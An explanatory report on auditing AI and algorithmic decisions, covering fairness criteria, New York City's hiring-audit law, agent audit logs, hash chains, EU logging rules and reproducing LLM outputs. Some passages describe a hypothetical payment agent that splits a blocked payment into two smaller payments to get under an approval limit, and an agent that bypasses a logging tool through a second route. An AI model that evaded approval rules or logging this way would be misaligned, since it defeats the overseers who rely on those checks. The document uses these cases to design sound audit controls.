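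The identity does not show which criterion is right, and Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. A judge reading a score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, which favours predictive parity. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, especially if a high score brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova calculates the effect of a simple policy that gives high scorers a longer penalty than low scorers. If the penalties differed by 12 months, then at ProPublica's error rates black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not.

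The two criteria also differ in how much data errors affect them. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists had built their two-year dataset. Correcting it cut the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values, so the first and last rows of the table are probably too high. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

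### The steps of a criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure for applying criteria, which they call a criterion audit. An independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another standard. The system must satisfy all the criteria together, and each criterion must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence. The researchers all work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, so they know the practice well but also have a commercial interest in it.

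An audit of a vendor's tool for screening job applications starts with scoping, in which the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the tool works and, for instance, whether the vendor has tested it for bias. The vendor then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more if necessary, and forms an initial opinion.

That opinion is provisional, because the documents could be false. The auditor verifies them before forming a final opinion, for example by reading official communication logs or watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The vendor may see the report before publication to correct factual errors or material omissions. The system then receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

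Verification has the same weakness as other attestation engagements, because the vendor's staff could repeat a calculation perfectly on incomplete data. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping. They still prefer to have the vendor test and the auditor verify, partly because auditors may not be impartial about the rigour of their own tests.

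### What New York City's hiring law requires

Lam and colleagues apply their procedure to New York City's Local Law 144. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

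DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the required calculations. The auditor computes the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor may leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and rate. The summary must also include the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

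This is a precise measure, but the rest of the law is looser. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A score given exactly the same weight as an interview is not covered. The data must come from real use of the tool, but auditors may use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term that DCWP has not defined. An employer can rely on figures pooled from many employers if it contributes its own data. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, those employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job.

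The law also sets no threshold that a tool must pass. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the results are, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so the ratio is unreliable, but an employer could publish a ratio like that and still meet the audit requirement. The required calculations leave out age, disability and whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A rejected applicant also can't use them to test their own rejection.

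Lam and colleagues turn the law into 14 criteria, each with more detailed conditions. To support the selection rates, the vendor must define what counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job offer, and justify the choice. It must disclose any user setting that affects the outcome, because two employers with different settings could get different rates from the same tool. It must also report the uncertainty in its impact ratios and justify any ratio below 0.8. Other criteria cover governance and risk assessment, such as a requirement that someone be accountable for bias risks and have influence over changes to the product.

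Some of these conditions are easy to check, such as the limit on the age of the data. Others only require the vendor to show that a choice was "appropriate", and two competent auditors might disagree about that. The criteria also include requirements on governance, which Local Law 144 does not. Lam and colleagues defend these additions by arguing that an auditor cannot judge how rigorous the bias figures are without knowing how the organisation produced them. That is a good argument for including them, but the additions mean that a vendor could fail this audit and still comply with the law.

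### Who sets the criteria, and when

In the COMPAS dispute, each side judged the tool by a criterion it had chosen. For auditors deciding whose criteria to accept, XRB presumes that criteria are suitable, unless there are signs to the contrary, if they are prescribed by law, or if they come from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process and are relevant to what readers need to know. Criteria can also come from a journal, a commercial product or the audited organisation, but the auditor may then have to do more work to establish that they are suitable.

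The presumption in favour of the law is only a starting point. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes impact ratios but sets no threshold for them, so a job applicant cannot use them to tell whether a tool is acceptable.

XRB considers an audit more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended users chose or helped choose the criteria. A lender that wrote its own fairness criterion could ask a regulator and a group representing borrowers to agree to it before the audit. If the criterion serves a special purpose, the auditor has to alert readers to that in the report.

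Lam and colleagues warn that little stops an auditing firm from making its audits easy to pass to win clients, and that clients can shop around for a favourable opinion. They also worry that companies will shape the standards to suit themselves. BABL AI wrote its own criteria, but it has published them in full, so outsiders can compare them with its competitors' criteria.

Even a good criterion loses much of its value if someone picks it after seeing the results. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes misuse within a single fairness measure from misuse across several. Within one measure, someone can keep comparing people by different attributes until a convenient result appears. This is a form of p-hacking, which means running many statistical tests and reporting the favourable ones. With 20 unrelated attributes and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 −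 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With several measures, a company can compute them all and publish the one on which its system looks fair, and the COMPAS figures show how much difference that choice can make.

The remedy is to write down and date the criteria before anyone sees the results, and to report every measure computed. Under a related XRB rule, an auditor may change the terms of an engagement only with reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence gathered before the change.

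Criteria chosen afterwards are still useful. If auditors could use only criteria fixed in advance, it would have been hard for ProPublica to raise the issue of false positive rates. Its analysis is good evidence of a problem and a reason to adopt a criterion for future scores. It is much weaker evidence that Northpointe broke a rule, because Northpointe could only have broken a rule that already applied.

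### Fixed rules and professional discretion

Some decisions depend on criteria that nobody can reduce to a calculation. For example, an insurance policy might cover theft only if the owner took "reasonable care", and an AI system might refuse a claim for a bicycle stolen from a locked garage because the owner had not chained it up.

The insurer could replace "reasonable care" with a rule that the owner must have locked the bicycle to a fixed object. Owners would know what to do, and any two auditors who accepted the same facts would reach the same verdict. A program could check thousands of claims. An auditor would also have less room to be lenient with the insurer.

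But the refusal in the garage case would satisfy this rule, even though many people would think the owner had been careful enough. Lam and colleagues see the same problem in regulation. Overly specific rules do not suit every system and can reduce an audit to a checklist, while overly broad rules are too easy to pass. They consider Local Law 144 too narrow, because it specifies in detail how to disclose impact ratios but does not require anyone to reduce bias. Companies can also design their systems around a detailed published rule. Lam and colleagues accept that this could happen to their own criteria, though they do not expect it to be a problem soon.

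Discretion would let an assessor pay the garage claim, but the result depends on how good the assessor and the auditor are. Lam and colleagues report that AI auditors learn to make borderline judgements largely on the job, with few training resources. If assessors and auditors are not well trained, two owners with the same facts could get different answers, and neither could show that theirs was wrong.

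A criterion that calls for judgement can still be suitable, because XRB asks only for "reasonably consistent" results. The insurer could list the relevant factors, such as the lock, the place and the value of the bicycle, and add worked examples, including one with a garage. It could then test the wording by having two trained assessors separately decide 100 past claims. If half the claims deserve payment, assessors who tossed coins would agree on about 50. If the trained assessors agree on only 60, the insurer should rewrite the criterion before holding an AI system to it.

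For most claims, a mixture probably works best. The insurer could keep the rule about locks and let a named assessor override it for a written reason. An auditor could then check the rule on every claim, count the overrides and read the reasons for them. If assessors override the rule in 2% of claims, it is working as a rule with exceptions, but if they override it in 40%, the insurer is deciding claims by some other criterion and should write that criterion down.

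## What has to be recorded, and how records are protected

To decide what to record, a company can list the facts an auditor would need to check whether a decision met the criterion. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices, but any payment above 10,000 first needs approval from a manager who did not request it.

| Part of the rule | What the record needs |
| --- | --- |
| Any payment above 10,000 | The amount, the currency and a payment number |
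| A manager approves it | The approver's identity, their role on that date, and the payment number and amount they approved |
| The manager did not request it | The requester's identity |
| Beforehand | The times of the approval and the payment |

The approved amount is easy to leave out of the log. If it is missing and the agent pays 21,000 after a manager approved 12,000, the log will contain an approval for the payment but won't reveal the discrepancy.

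Suppose the log has everything in the table except the approver's identity. Every payment above the limit has an entry reading "approved: yes" with a time, but the approver may have been a manager, the person who requested the payment, or the agent itself. Logging the agent's tool calls, response times and error messages would not settle who approved it. The firm can start recording approvers' names, but it can't determine whether past payments followed the rule unless those names are recorded elsewhere, such as in an email.

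Nian and colleagues prove a proposition about missing fields that applies to the approval rule. Their proof is that an auditor needs every field a rule requires to decide whether the rule was met, and can collect those fields only from the relevant steps, which here are the request, the approval and the payment. If a required field is missing from all three, the auditor cannot decide whether the rule was met.

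The proposition is slightly too strong for individual cases. A payment of 800 complies whoever approved it, and a payment of 15,000 marked "approved: no" is a violation. The missing name matters only for large payments that somebody did approve, but the rule exists for those payments. A field can also be filled in for some entries and blank for others, so an auditor has to check both that the log has the field and that the firm fills it in.

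### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues define a verdict with five parts: action, context, finding, responsible party and protection. Each part depends on one property of the record, which they call a dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | What the auditor asks | Main metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields preserved for each recorded action |
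| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; total size of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain |
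| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

Most dimensions have two metrics because a record can score high on one and low on the other. If a payment agent takes 20 relevant actions and the log has an entry for each, the log scores 100% on the first metric. But if the entries record only that the agent called the payment tool, without the amount or the recipient, the log scores close to zero on the second. Similarly, a record that covers 90% of a run's phases might be missing a phase with one step or a phase with a thousand steps.

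Context can change what an action means. Suppose the agent tries to pay an invoice of 19,000, a check blocks the payment for lack of approval, and the agent then makes two payments of 9,500, each under the approval limit. An auditor who sees only these two payments would find nothing wrong, but the blocked attempt suggests that the agent was evading the rule. Nian and colleagues report that current tools for tracing agents rarely record retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers as separate phases.

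In the same way, a log can fail to show who was responsible. In one of their examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which picks an outside add-on that fetches sensitive data. If the log records only B's request for the data, it doesn't show that A started the task or how B came to use the add-on.

The metrics are useful as a checklist, but a good score can mislead. Because every rule counts equally, a firm with 20 rules could report that its records are sufficient to check compliance with 95% of them, even if the one it can't check is the approval rule. To calculate the share of actions that were recorded, the auditor also needs a count of all the actions that took place. The log can't supply that count, so the auditor needs another source, such as a bank statement.

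It is hard to say how common these gaps are. Nian and colleagues ran a security scanner on six well-known open-source agent projects and got 617 findings, 64% of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings concern security flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about audit records. The scanner also produces false alarms. When the team ran a later version on OpenClaw, an AI assistant, automated triage dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as probably false.

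Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms in 2026. Of the 20 that build and release software, 13 record by default who approved a release and when. Only 8 of the 27 that run AI models and agents do so. Several platforms record who requested a deployment but never who approved it. The most complete record among the agent platforms is switched off by default, and nobody can recover the entries for the time it was off. These approvals are for deployments rather than payments, but leaving out the approver's name causes the same problem.

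### Which system made the decision

A log should also identify the system configuration behind each decision. Suppose a lender's log labels every refusal "version 12", and an engineer edits the system's instructions on seasonal income without changing the label. Refusals from before and after the edit now look as if they came from the same system, and an auditor who later tests version 12 is testing a different system from the one that refused the earlier applicants.

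A digest computed from the content avoids this. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Changing one character gives a completely different digest, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest. The lender could put the whole system configuration into one file, compute its digest, and store the digest with every decision. After Tuesday's edit the digest would change even if the engineer forgot to update the label. The lender also has to keep the file itself, because nobody can work out the instructions from the digest.

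Some settings, such as the database address, are supposed to differ between testing and live use, so a digest of everything would raise a false alarm at every release. Azarang therefore separates what must match, such as the source code, the instructions and the model, from what may differ, such as the name of the environment. The criterion has to include this split, since someone could otherwise hide a real change by calling it a difference in environment.

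None of the 47 platforms in Azarang's survey records a content-based identity for the whole configuration by default. Two offer something close as an option. Among the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 record a version of the configuration by default that nobody is supposed to be able to change, but they identify it by a number or a name. That is much better than nothing, though the version may leave out things that affect behaviour:

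- Google's Vertex AI stores the addresses of some components in each version, and the content at an address could change.
- On Vercel, a team can change which model answers requests without changing the deployment's identity.
- Ollama does compute a digest over a model's weights, system prompt and parameters, but the digest leaves out the software setup around them.

A model's name doesn't reliably identify it. Azarang cites research on the largest model registry that found about 41% of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Companies that rent a model over the internet can hash only the name they call it by. *Silent Updates*, another study Azarang cites, examined nine vendors and seven hosting companies and found that none published anything that would let an outsider verify which model they were serving.

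The survey graded documentation, so a platform might record more or less than its vendor describes. Azarang used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to grade every platform twice, with the second pass blind to the first. The two passes agreed on configuration identity for 43 of the 47 platforms, and the blind pass found no platform that records a content-based identity by default. One counterexample would refute the main finding. The market is also changing quickly. OpenAI, for example, had scheduled its versioned prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, while Anthropic was introducing versions that cover an agent's full configuration.

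Azarang's fourteen evidence records all had an empty identity field, so no one could tell from them whether the tested system was the one that went live. More records with the same gap would not have helped. The cause was a wiring error, which the team repaired within a week. In the same organisation, a file listing the parts of a release had every digest right but had given the wrong release name for twelve releases in a row. A logging system could prevent the first failure by rejecting any record with an empty identity field, and catch the second by checking each label, such as a release name, against its digest.

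### How a hash chain works, step by step

An auditor also needs to know whether somebody has changed the record since the decision. A hash chain makes many changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1))

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses this method with SHA-256 in an open-source logging library. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous entry's hash.

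In the loan example, one entry records the application, a second records an income of 4,000 and debts of 1,840, and a third records the refusal.

1. h₁ = H(application, GENESIS)
2. h₂ = H(income and debts, h₁)
3. h₃ = H(refusal, h₂)

Suppose somebody later changes the income to 3,900 to make the refusal look safer. An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets a value different from the stored h₂. The forger could replace h₂ too, but the logging system computed h₃ from the old h₂, so the forger would also have to recompute h₃ and every hash after it to hide the change.

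Anyone who controls the whole log can easily rebuild its hash chain. The hash function is public and fast, and a laptop can rebuild a chain of a million short entries in seconds. If nobody else has a copy of the old hashes, nobody can tell the rebuilt chain from an unaltered one. The owner can also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms nobody has altered or truncated the log. For an unsigned chain, that is true only if the auditor knows from another source what the last hash should be.

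The lender can add a digital signature to each entry using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot rebuild the chain undetected, but the lender can, because it can sign the new version. Signatures still help against a dishonest lender if someone has kept an older signed copy, because two conflicting versions with valid signatures prove that the lender, or someone who had its key, signed both.

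Giving the latest hash to an outsider is a better defence against the owner. If the lender sends its latest hash to a regulator or a public timestamping service every night, any later change to an entry made before that night produces a hash that doesn't match the one deposited. The lender can still rewrite entries made since the last deposit without detection, so more frequent deposits give better protection. In the table, "detected" in the last column applies only to entries made before the last deposit.

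| What happens | Unsigned chain with no outside copy | Each entry signed by the lender | Latest hash held by an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder edits one old entry | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder without the key rebuilds the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The lender rebuilds the chain | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Somebody deletes the newest entries | Missed | Missed | Detected |
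| Nobody logs a refusal in the first place | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The income was wrong when the system logged it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Nian and colleagues grade integrity as no protection (0), a log that only accepts additions (1), a hash chain (2), or signatures (3). The scale is reasonable for protection against intruders, but it has no level for copies held by outsiders. A level 3 log whose owner holds the only key and the only copy is weaker evidence against that owner than a level 2 log whose hashes go to a regulator every night.

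Detecting the problems in the last two rows of the table requires evidence from outside the log. An auditor can look for missing events by comparing the log with a source the company does not control, such as a bank's list of payments or refusal letters applicants have kept. The auditor still needs the payslip to catch the wrong income, because a hash chain protects whatever figure was recorded, even if it is wrong.

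### The audit-trail design of Ojewale and colleagues

Ojewale and colleagues build their hash chain into a larger design that captures events, stores them and lets auditors search them. Small programs called emitters attach to the tools a team already uses to train, deploy and run models, and they write events to the chain automatically. People add approvals, waivers and formal statements through a separate tool that writes to the same chain. The record of a human decision must include an owner, a reason and a scope, and can include conditions or links to documents such as risk assessments.

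Every event has the same core fields: its own identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and the hashes of this entry and the previous one. A signature is optional. An organisation in a regulated sector can add rules, for example that an approval must come before any deployment. An auditor could then find every deployment that lacked prior approval.

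In one scenario, a bank's AI assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. Many banks would have to piece together what happened from configuration files, software logs and emails. With an audit trail, investigators could look up which model version and instructions were live that day, who had approved the release, and under what conditions. Ojewale and colleagues say the trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so investigators would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice.

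In the loan case, this design would identify the system and the people behind it well, but it might not preserve the income figure. The part of the library that records live use stores hashes of each request and response, with an optional short preview. An auditor who has the original request could confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody could read the figure of 4,000 from the hash itself. Ojewale and colleagues suggest linking the trail to fuller internal logs with stricter access. The lender then has to protect those logs and keep them for as long as anyone might need to test the decision.

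Nian and colleagues say the design protects strongly against tampering, but object that it is organized around the life cycle of a model, from training to monitoring, rather than the actions of an agent. It has standard events for the start of training and the end of a deployment, but none for a tool call, a retry or a task that one agent delegates to another. A firm whose agent pays invoices would have to define those events itself.

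### What protected records cost

Nian and colleagues measured how much delay protected logging adds, using Aegis, a tool that some of them built. Aegis sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call runs, Aegis inspects it, checks it against the firm's policies, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It then writes a signed entry in a hash chain.

Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These figures cover the whole check, not just signing. Since a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, the median delay adds less than 1% to the response time. The test doesn't measure other overhead, such as storage and the time people spend on approvals. Aegis also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a firm that makes 100,000 harmless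 calls a day would get 1,200 false alarms a day.

A tool in this position also reduces the number of unlogged events. If Aegis is the only route to the firm's bank account, the agent cannot pay anyone without creating a record. If the agent has a second route, such as a stored password for the bank's website, it can bypass the log. Aegis records which agent made a call, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, so the log could lack the identity of the person who requested the payment, which the approval rule requires.

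### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only an agent's final text survives, for instance when somebody pastes a report into an email without the data about who produced it. Nian and colleagues describe a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing, which uses a secret key to make small statistical changes to each agent's choice of words as it writes. An auditor with the key records can later look for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote each passage.

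With teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, it was right only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would score 17% to 25% on simple accuracy, so the other methods' low scores suggest that the test used a stricter measure. Even so, a method that is wrong more than three times out of four provides poor evidence against any particular agent.

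The method also cannot help a firm that didn't have it running before the logs went missing. It recovers who wrote each passage and the order of the passages, but not whether a payment was approved. The tests covered removed identifiers, scrambled boundaries and redacted text, but not deliberate attempts to erase the pattern, which an auditor might face in a dispute.

Analysis cannot recover a field that is missing from every entry and has left no trace in the surviving records. Similarly, if a firm signs its old logs today, the signature protects them only from today onwards, and someone may already have edited them.

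Others may still have records that the firm has lost. A bank has a record of when it made a payment, and an applicant may have the refusal letter and the payslip. These sources can fill some gaps, but they will rarely show what instructions the system was following.

### What EU law and the draft standards require

The EU's AI Act will make logging a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for credit scoring and hiring. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

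BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, summarises two other articles on keeping the logs. Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep any logs under their control. As passed in 2024, it also sets a six-month minimum. Article 26(6) requires deployers, who use the system, to keep theirs for at least six months.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging requirement now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

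Article 12 does not list the fields that a lender should record, and standards are meant to supply more detail. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in early June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. In mid-November, DIN's project page for the planned German edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still cited the final draft of the European text. A company can plan from the draft, but the final wording may differ.

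An earlier draft, circulated in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists possible parts of a log entry, such as a timestamp, the source, the type of event and the data. It leaves the choice of which events to log largely to a risk assessment. The organisation must explain and justify how it decides which events are relevant, so an auditor at least has a written justification to examine. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is realistic, but a field added after six months will be missing from the records of earlier decisions.

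A second draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, ties logging more closely to the AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970. The European standards body released it for comment in May 2026. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a sensible test of a product, but it is weak for individual decisions. The lender's system could be the right version, used for its intended purpose, and still refuse an applicant because of an outdated income figure. Verifying the version also requires a reliable identifier for the configuration, which most platforms do not record by default.

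The draft has separate, more specific rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These rules cover recording the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review the results. A similar list for credit decisions might include the income figure, its date and source, the policy version and the identity of any human reviewer.

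### How long to keep the records, and what to leave out

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs of a disputed decision. An applicant who is refused in January might learn in September that the lender used an old income figure, and by then the lender may have lawfully deleted the log. When a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft in CEN's framework would require the organisation to keep logs longer, until someone could identify the harm and attribute it, which could take years for a loan.

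But keeping everything for years puts personal data at risk. A lender that refused 10,000 people would hold all their incomes, debts and employers in one place, and a single breach could expose them all. Full records can also conflict with data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, restricted access, redaction and cryptographic methods, but say they have not established which of these would leave records good enough for an audit.

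The lender can also work backwards from the criterion to decide what to leave out of the record. To test a rule about current income, an auditor needs the income figure, its date and the type of document it came from, but not the rest of the payslip, such as a home address or tax number. The same approach applies to any reasoning text the model writes, which may contain personal details and may not reflect what produced the decision.

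The lender could also delete the payslip after checking it and keep only its digest. If the applicant later disputes the refusal, an auditor can use the digest to confirm that the applicant's file is the one the lender saw. This greatly reduces the sensitive data the lender has to store, but it works only if the applicant has kept that exact file, because a new scan of the same payslip would have a different digest.

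A digest of a single number gives almost no privacy. If monthly incomes are whole numbers below 20,000, anyone who obtains the digest can hash all 20,000 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the number before hashing and store that value separately under tighter control.

Deletion can also damage a hash chain. If the chain contains the income itself, removing the figure makes the entry fail verification. The lender can avoid this by putting only a randomised digest of the personal data in the chain and keeping the data elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the data and the random value, and the chain still passes verification. The auditor can then confirm that an entry existed and that nobody has altered it, but can no longer check whether the refusal met a rule about income.

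For this reason a lender should set its retention period and its audit schedule together. If it deletes its records after six months and has an audit every December, the auditor will find no usable records for most of the first half of the year.

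## Re-running and re-judging a single decision

An auditor who has the records can test a refusal directly instead of asking the lender whether it was correct. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* ranks four ways of testing a company's internal controls by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table applies them to the refused loan, from least evidence to most.

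| Procedure | Applied to the refused loan | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inquiry | Ask the lending manager whether the system uses current incomes | The manager may be mistaken, or may have a reason to say yes |
| Observation | Watch the system handle an application | It covers only that moment, and staff may take more care with an auditor present |
| Inspection | Read the log and the payslip | Either document may be wrong |
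| Re-performance | Work out the decision again | Any error in the starting figures |

Inquiry ranks last because evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than what someone tells the auditor, as in XRB's rules of thumb. Under a companion standard, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, answers from company staff are not enough on their own to show that a control works.

Asking an AI system why it refused a loan is also inquiry. The system writes its answer after the decision, and the answer can sound convincing without matching what happened. Azarang applied the ranking strictly in a study of software projects, marking a question undetermined when the public records could not settle it instead of asking the developers.

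The ranking describes tests of controls and does not always hold for a single decision. Re-performing the calculation 1,840 / 4,000 always gives 46%, so it misses the error that inspecting the payslip reveals.

For a fixed rule such as the 43% limit, the auditor can redo the arithmetic. When there is no formula, as with many AI decisions, the auditor can re-run the case by giving it to the same system again, or re-judge it by giving it to qualified people. The PCAOB defines re-performance as "independent execution", so if the lender's engineers re-run the case while the auditor watches, the test is closer to observation than to re-performance.

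*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI agents that trade, proposes re-running decisions as a routine audit test. Auditors would sample decisions, replay them, and report how often the replay matches the original. An auditor should be able to reproduce a sampled decision, or explain why the replay differs, from the records alone and without relying on the agent's own account.

### What has to stay the same

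A fair re-run of a language model needs much more than the original prompt. The auditor has to fix:

- the application and every document the system retrieved, as they stood at the time
- the model's weights, and the numerical precision at which it ran
- the instructions, tool definitions and software versions
- the sampling settings, including the seed that fixes the random choices
- the replies the system received from its tools
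- as far as possible, the type and number of processors

Tool replies are easy to overlook when re-running a decision. If a lending agent queries a credit bureau again, it may get newer data and approve the loan for that reason alone. The auditor should give the agent the saved reply instead.

The records also have to be well organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor searched each run's records for specified evidence. When the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, the auditor found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and none of the decisions could be replayed. The replay took one component's proposal from the record rather than generating it again, so it tested only the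 steps around that component's judgement.

An agent can also reach the same decision through different steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) shows that how consistent repeated runs look depends on whether one compares the decisions, the set of tools used, or the order of the tool calls. Suppose a lending agent refuses an applicant in both the original run and the re-run, but opens the income document only in the original. Only the original run would then meet a criterion that requires the lender to check income.

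### Why identical input can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and usually chooses at random among the more likely ones. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always choose the token with the highest score. Its answers can still vary, because the scores vary slightly between runs.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

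Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. The same batch gives the same result each time, but users can't control how many other requests arrive. A borderline applicant's result could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

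Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the server's routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

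Most of those differences were probably harmless changes of wording, but small changes can also affect results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both standard deviations fell to zero on that test when the model used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the common 16-bit format. The accuracy of a non-reasoning model of the same size varied by less than 2 points even in 16-bit. Reasoning models write long chains of text before they answer, and one changed token early on can change the rest of the text.

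*LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical output every time on financial tasks at temperature zero, while larger models were less consistent. It recommends small models for regulated work. Given Yuan and colleagues' results, a lender should test its own model on its own task, including on different hardware, rather than rely on size alone.

Making a model's answers reproducible used to slow it down substantially. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with its improved batch-invariant routines. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed a reproducible answer could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Newer methods have reduced the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps answers reproducible by controlling the shape of each batch, and achieves 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant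 methods. *Detent* (November 2026) presents a batch-invariant method that runs at close to normal speed.

An auditor should still test any setting labelled "deterministic". *Vosti* (2026) varied batch size and three other aspects of how servers process a prompt, and found mismatched logits in the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. A logit mismatch does not always change the answer, but it means those modes do not guarantee an exact repeat.

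### Checking an output without an exact repeat

An auditor can also allow for small numerical differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed a recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model, using the original random seed. At each position they compare the recorded token with the one the trusted copy would have chosen:

δ = z(trusted copy's token) − z(recorded token)

Here z is a token's logit plus the random noise that the seed determines. If the trusted copy picks the recorded token, δ is zero. If it scores its own token at 12.40 and the recorded token at 12.38, δ is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A δ of 5 would suggest a different model, different settings or an altered record.

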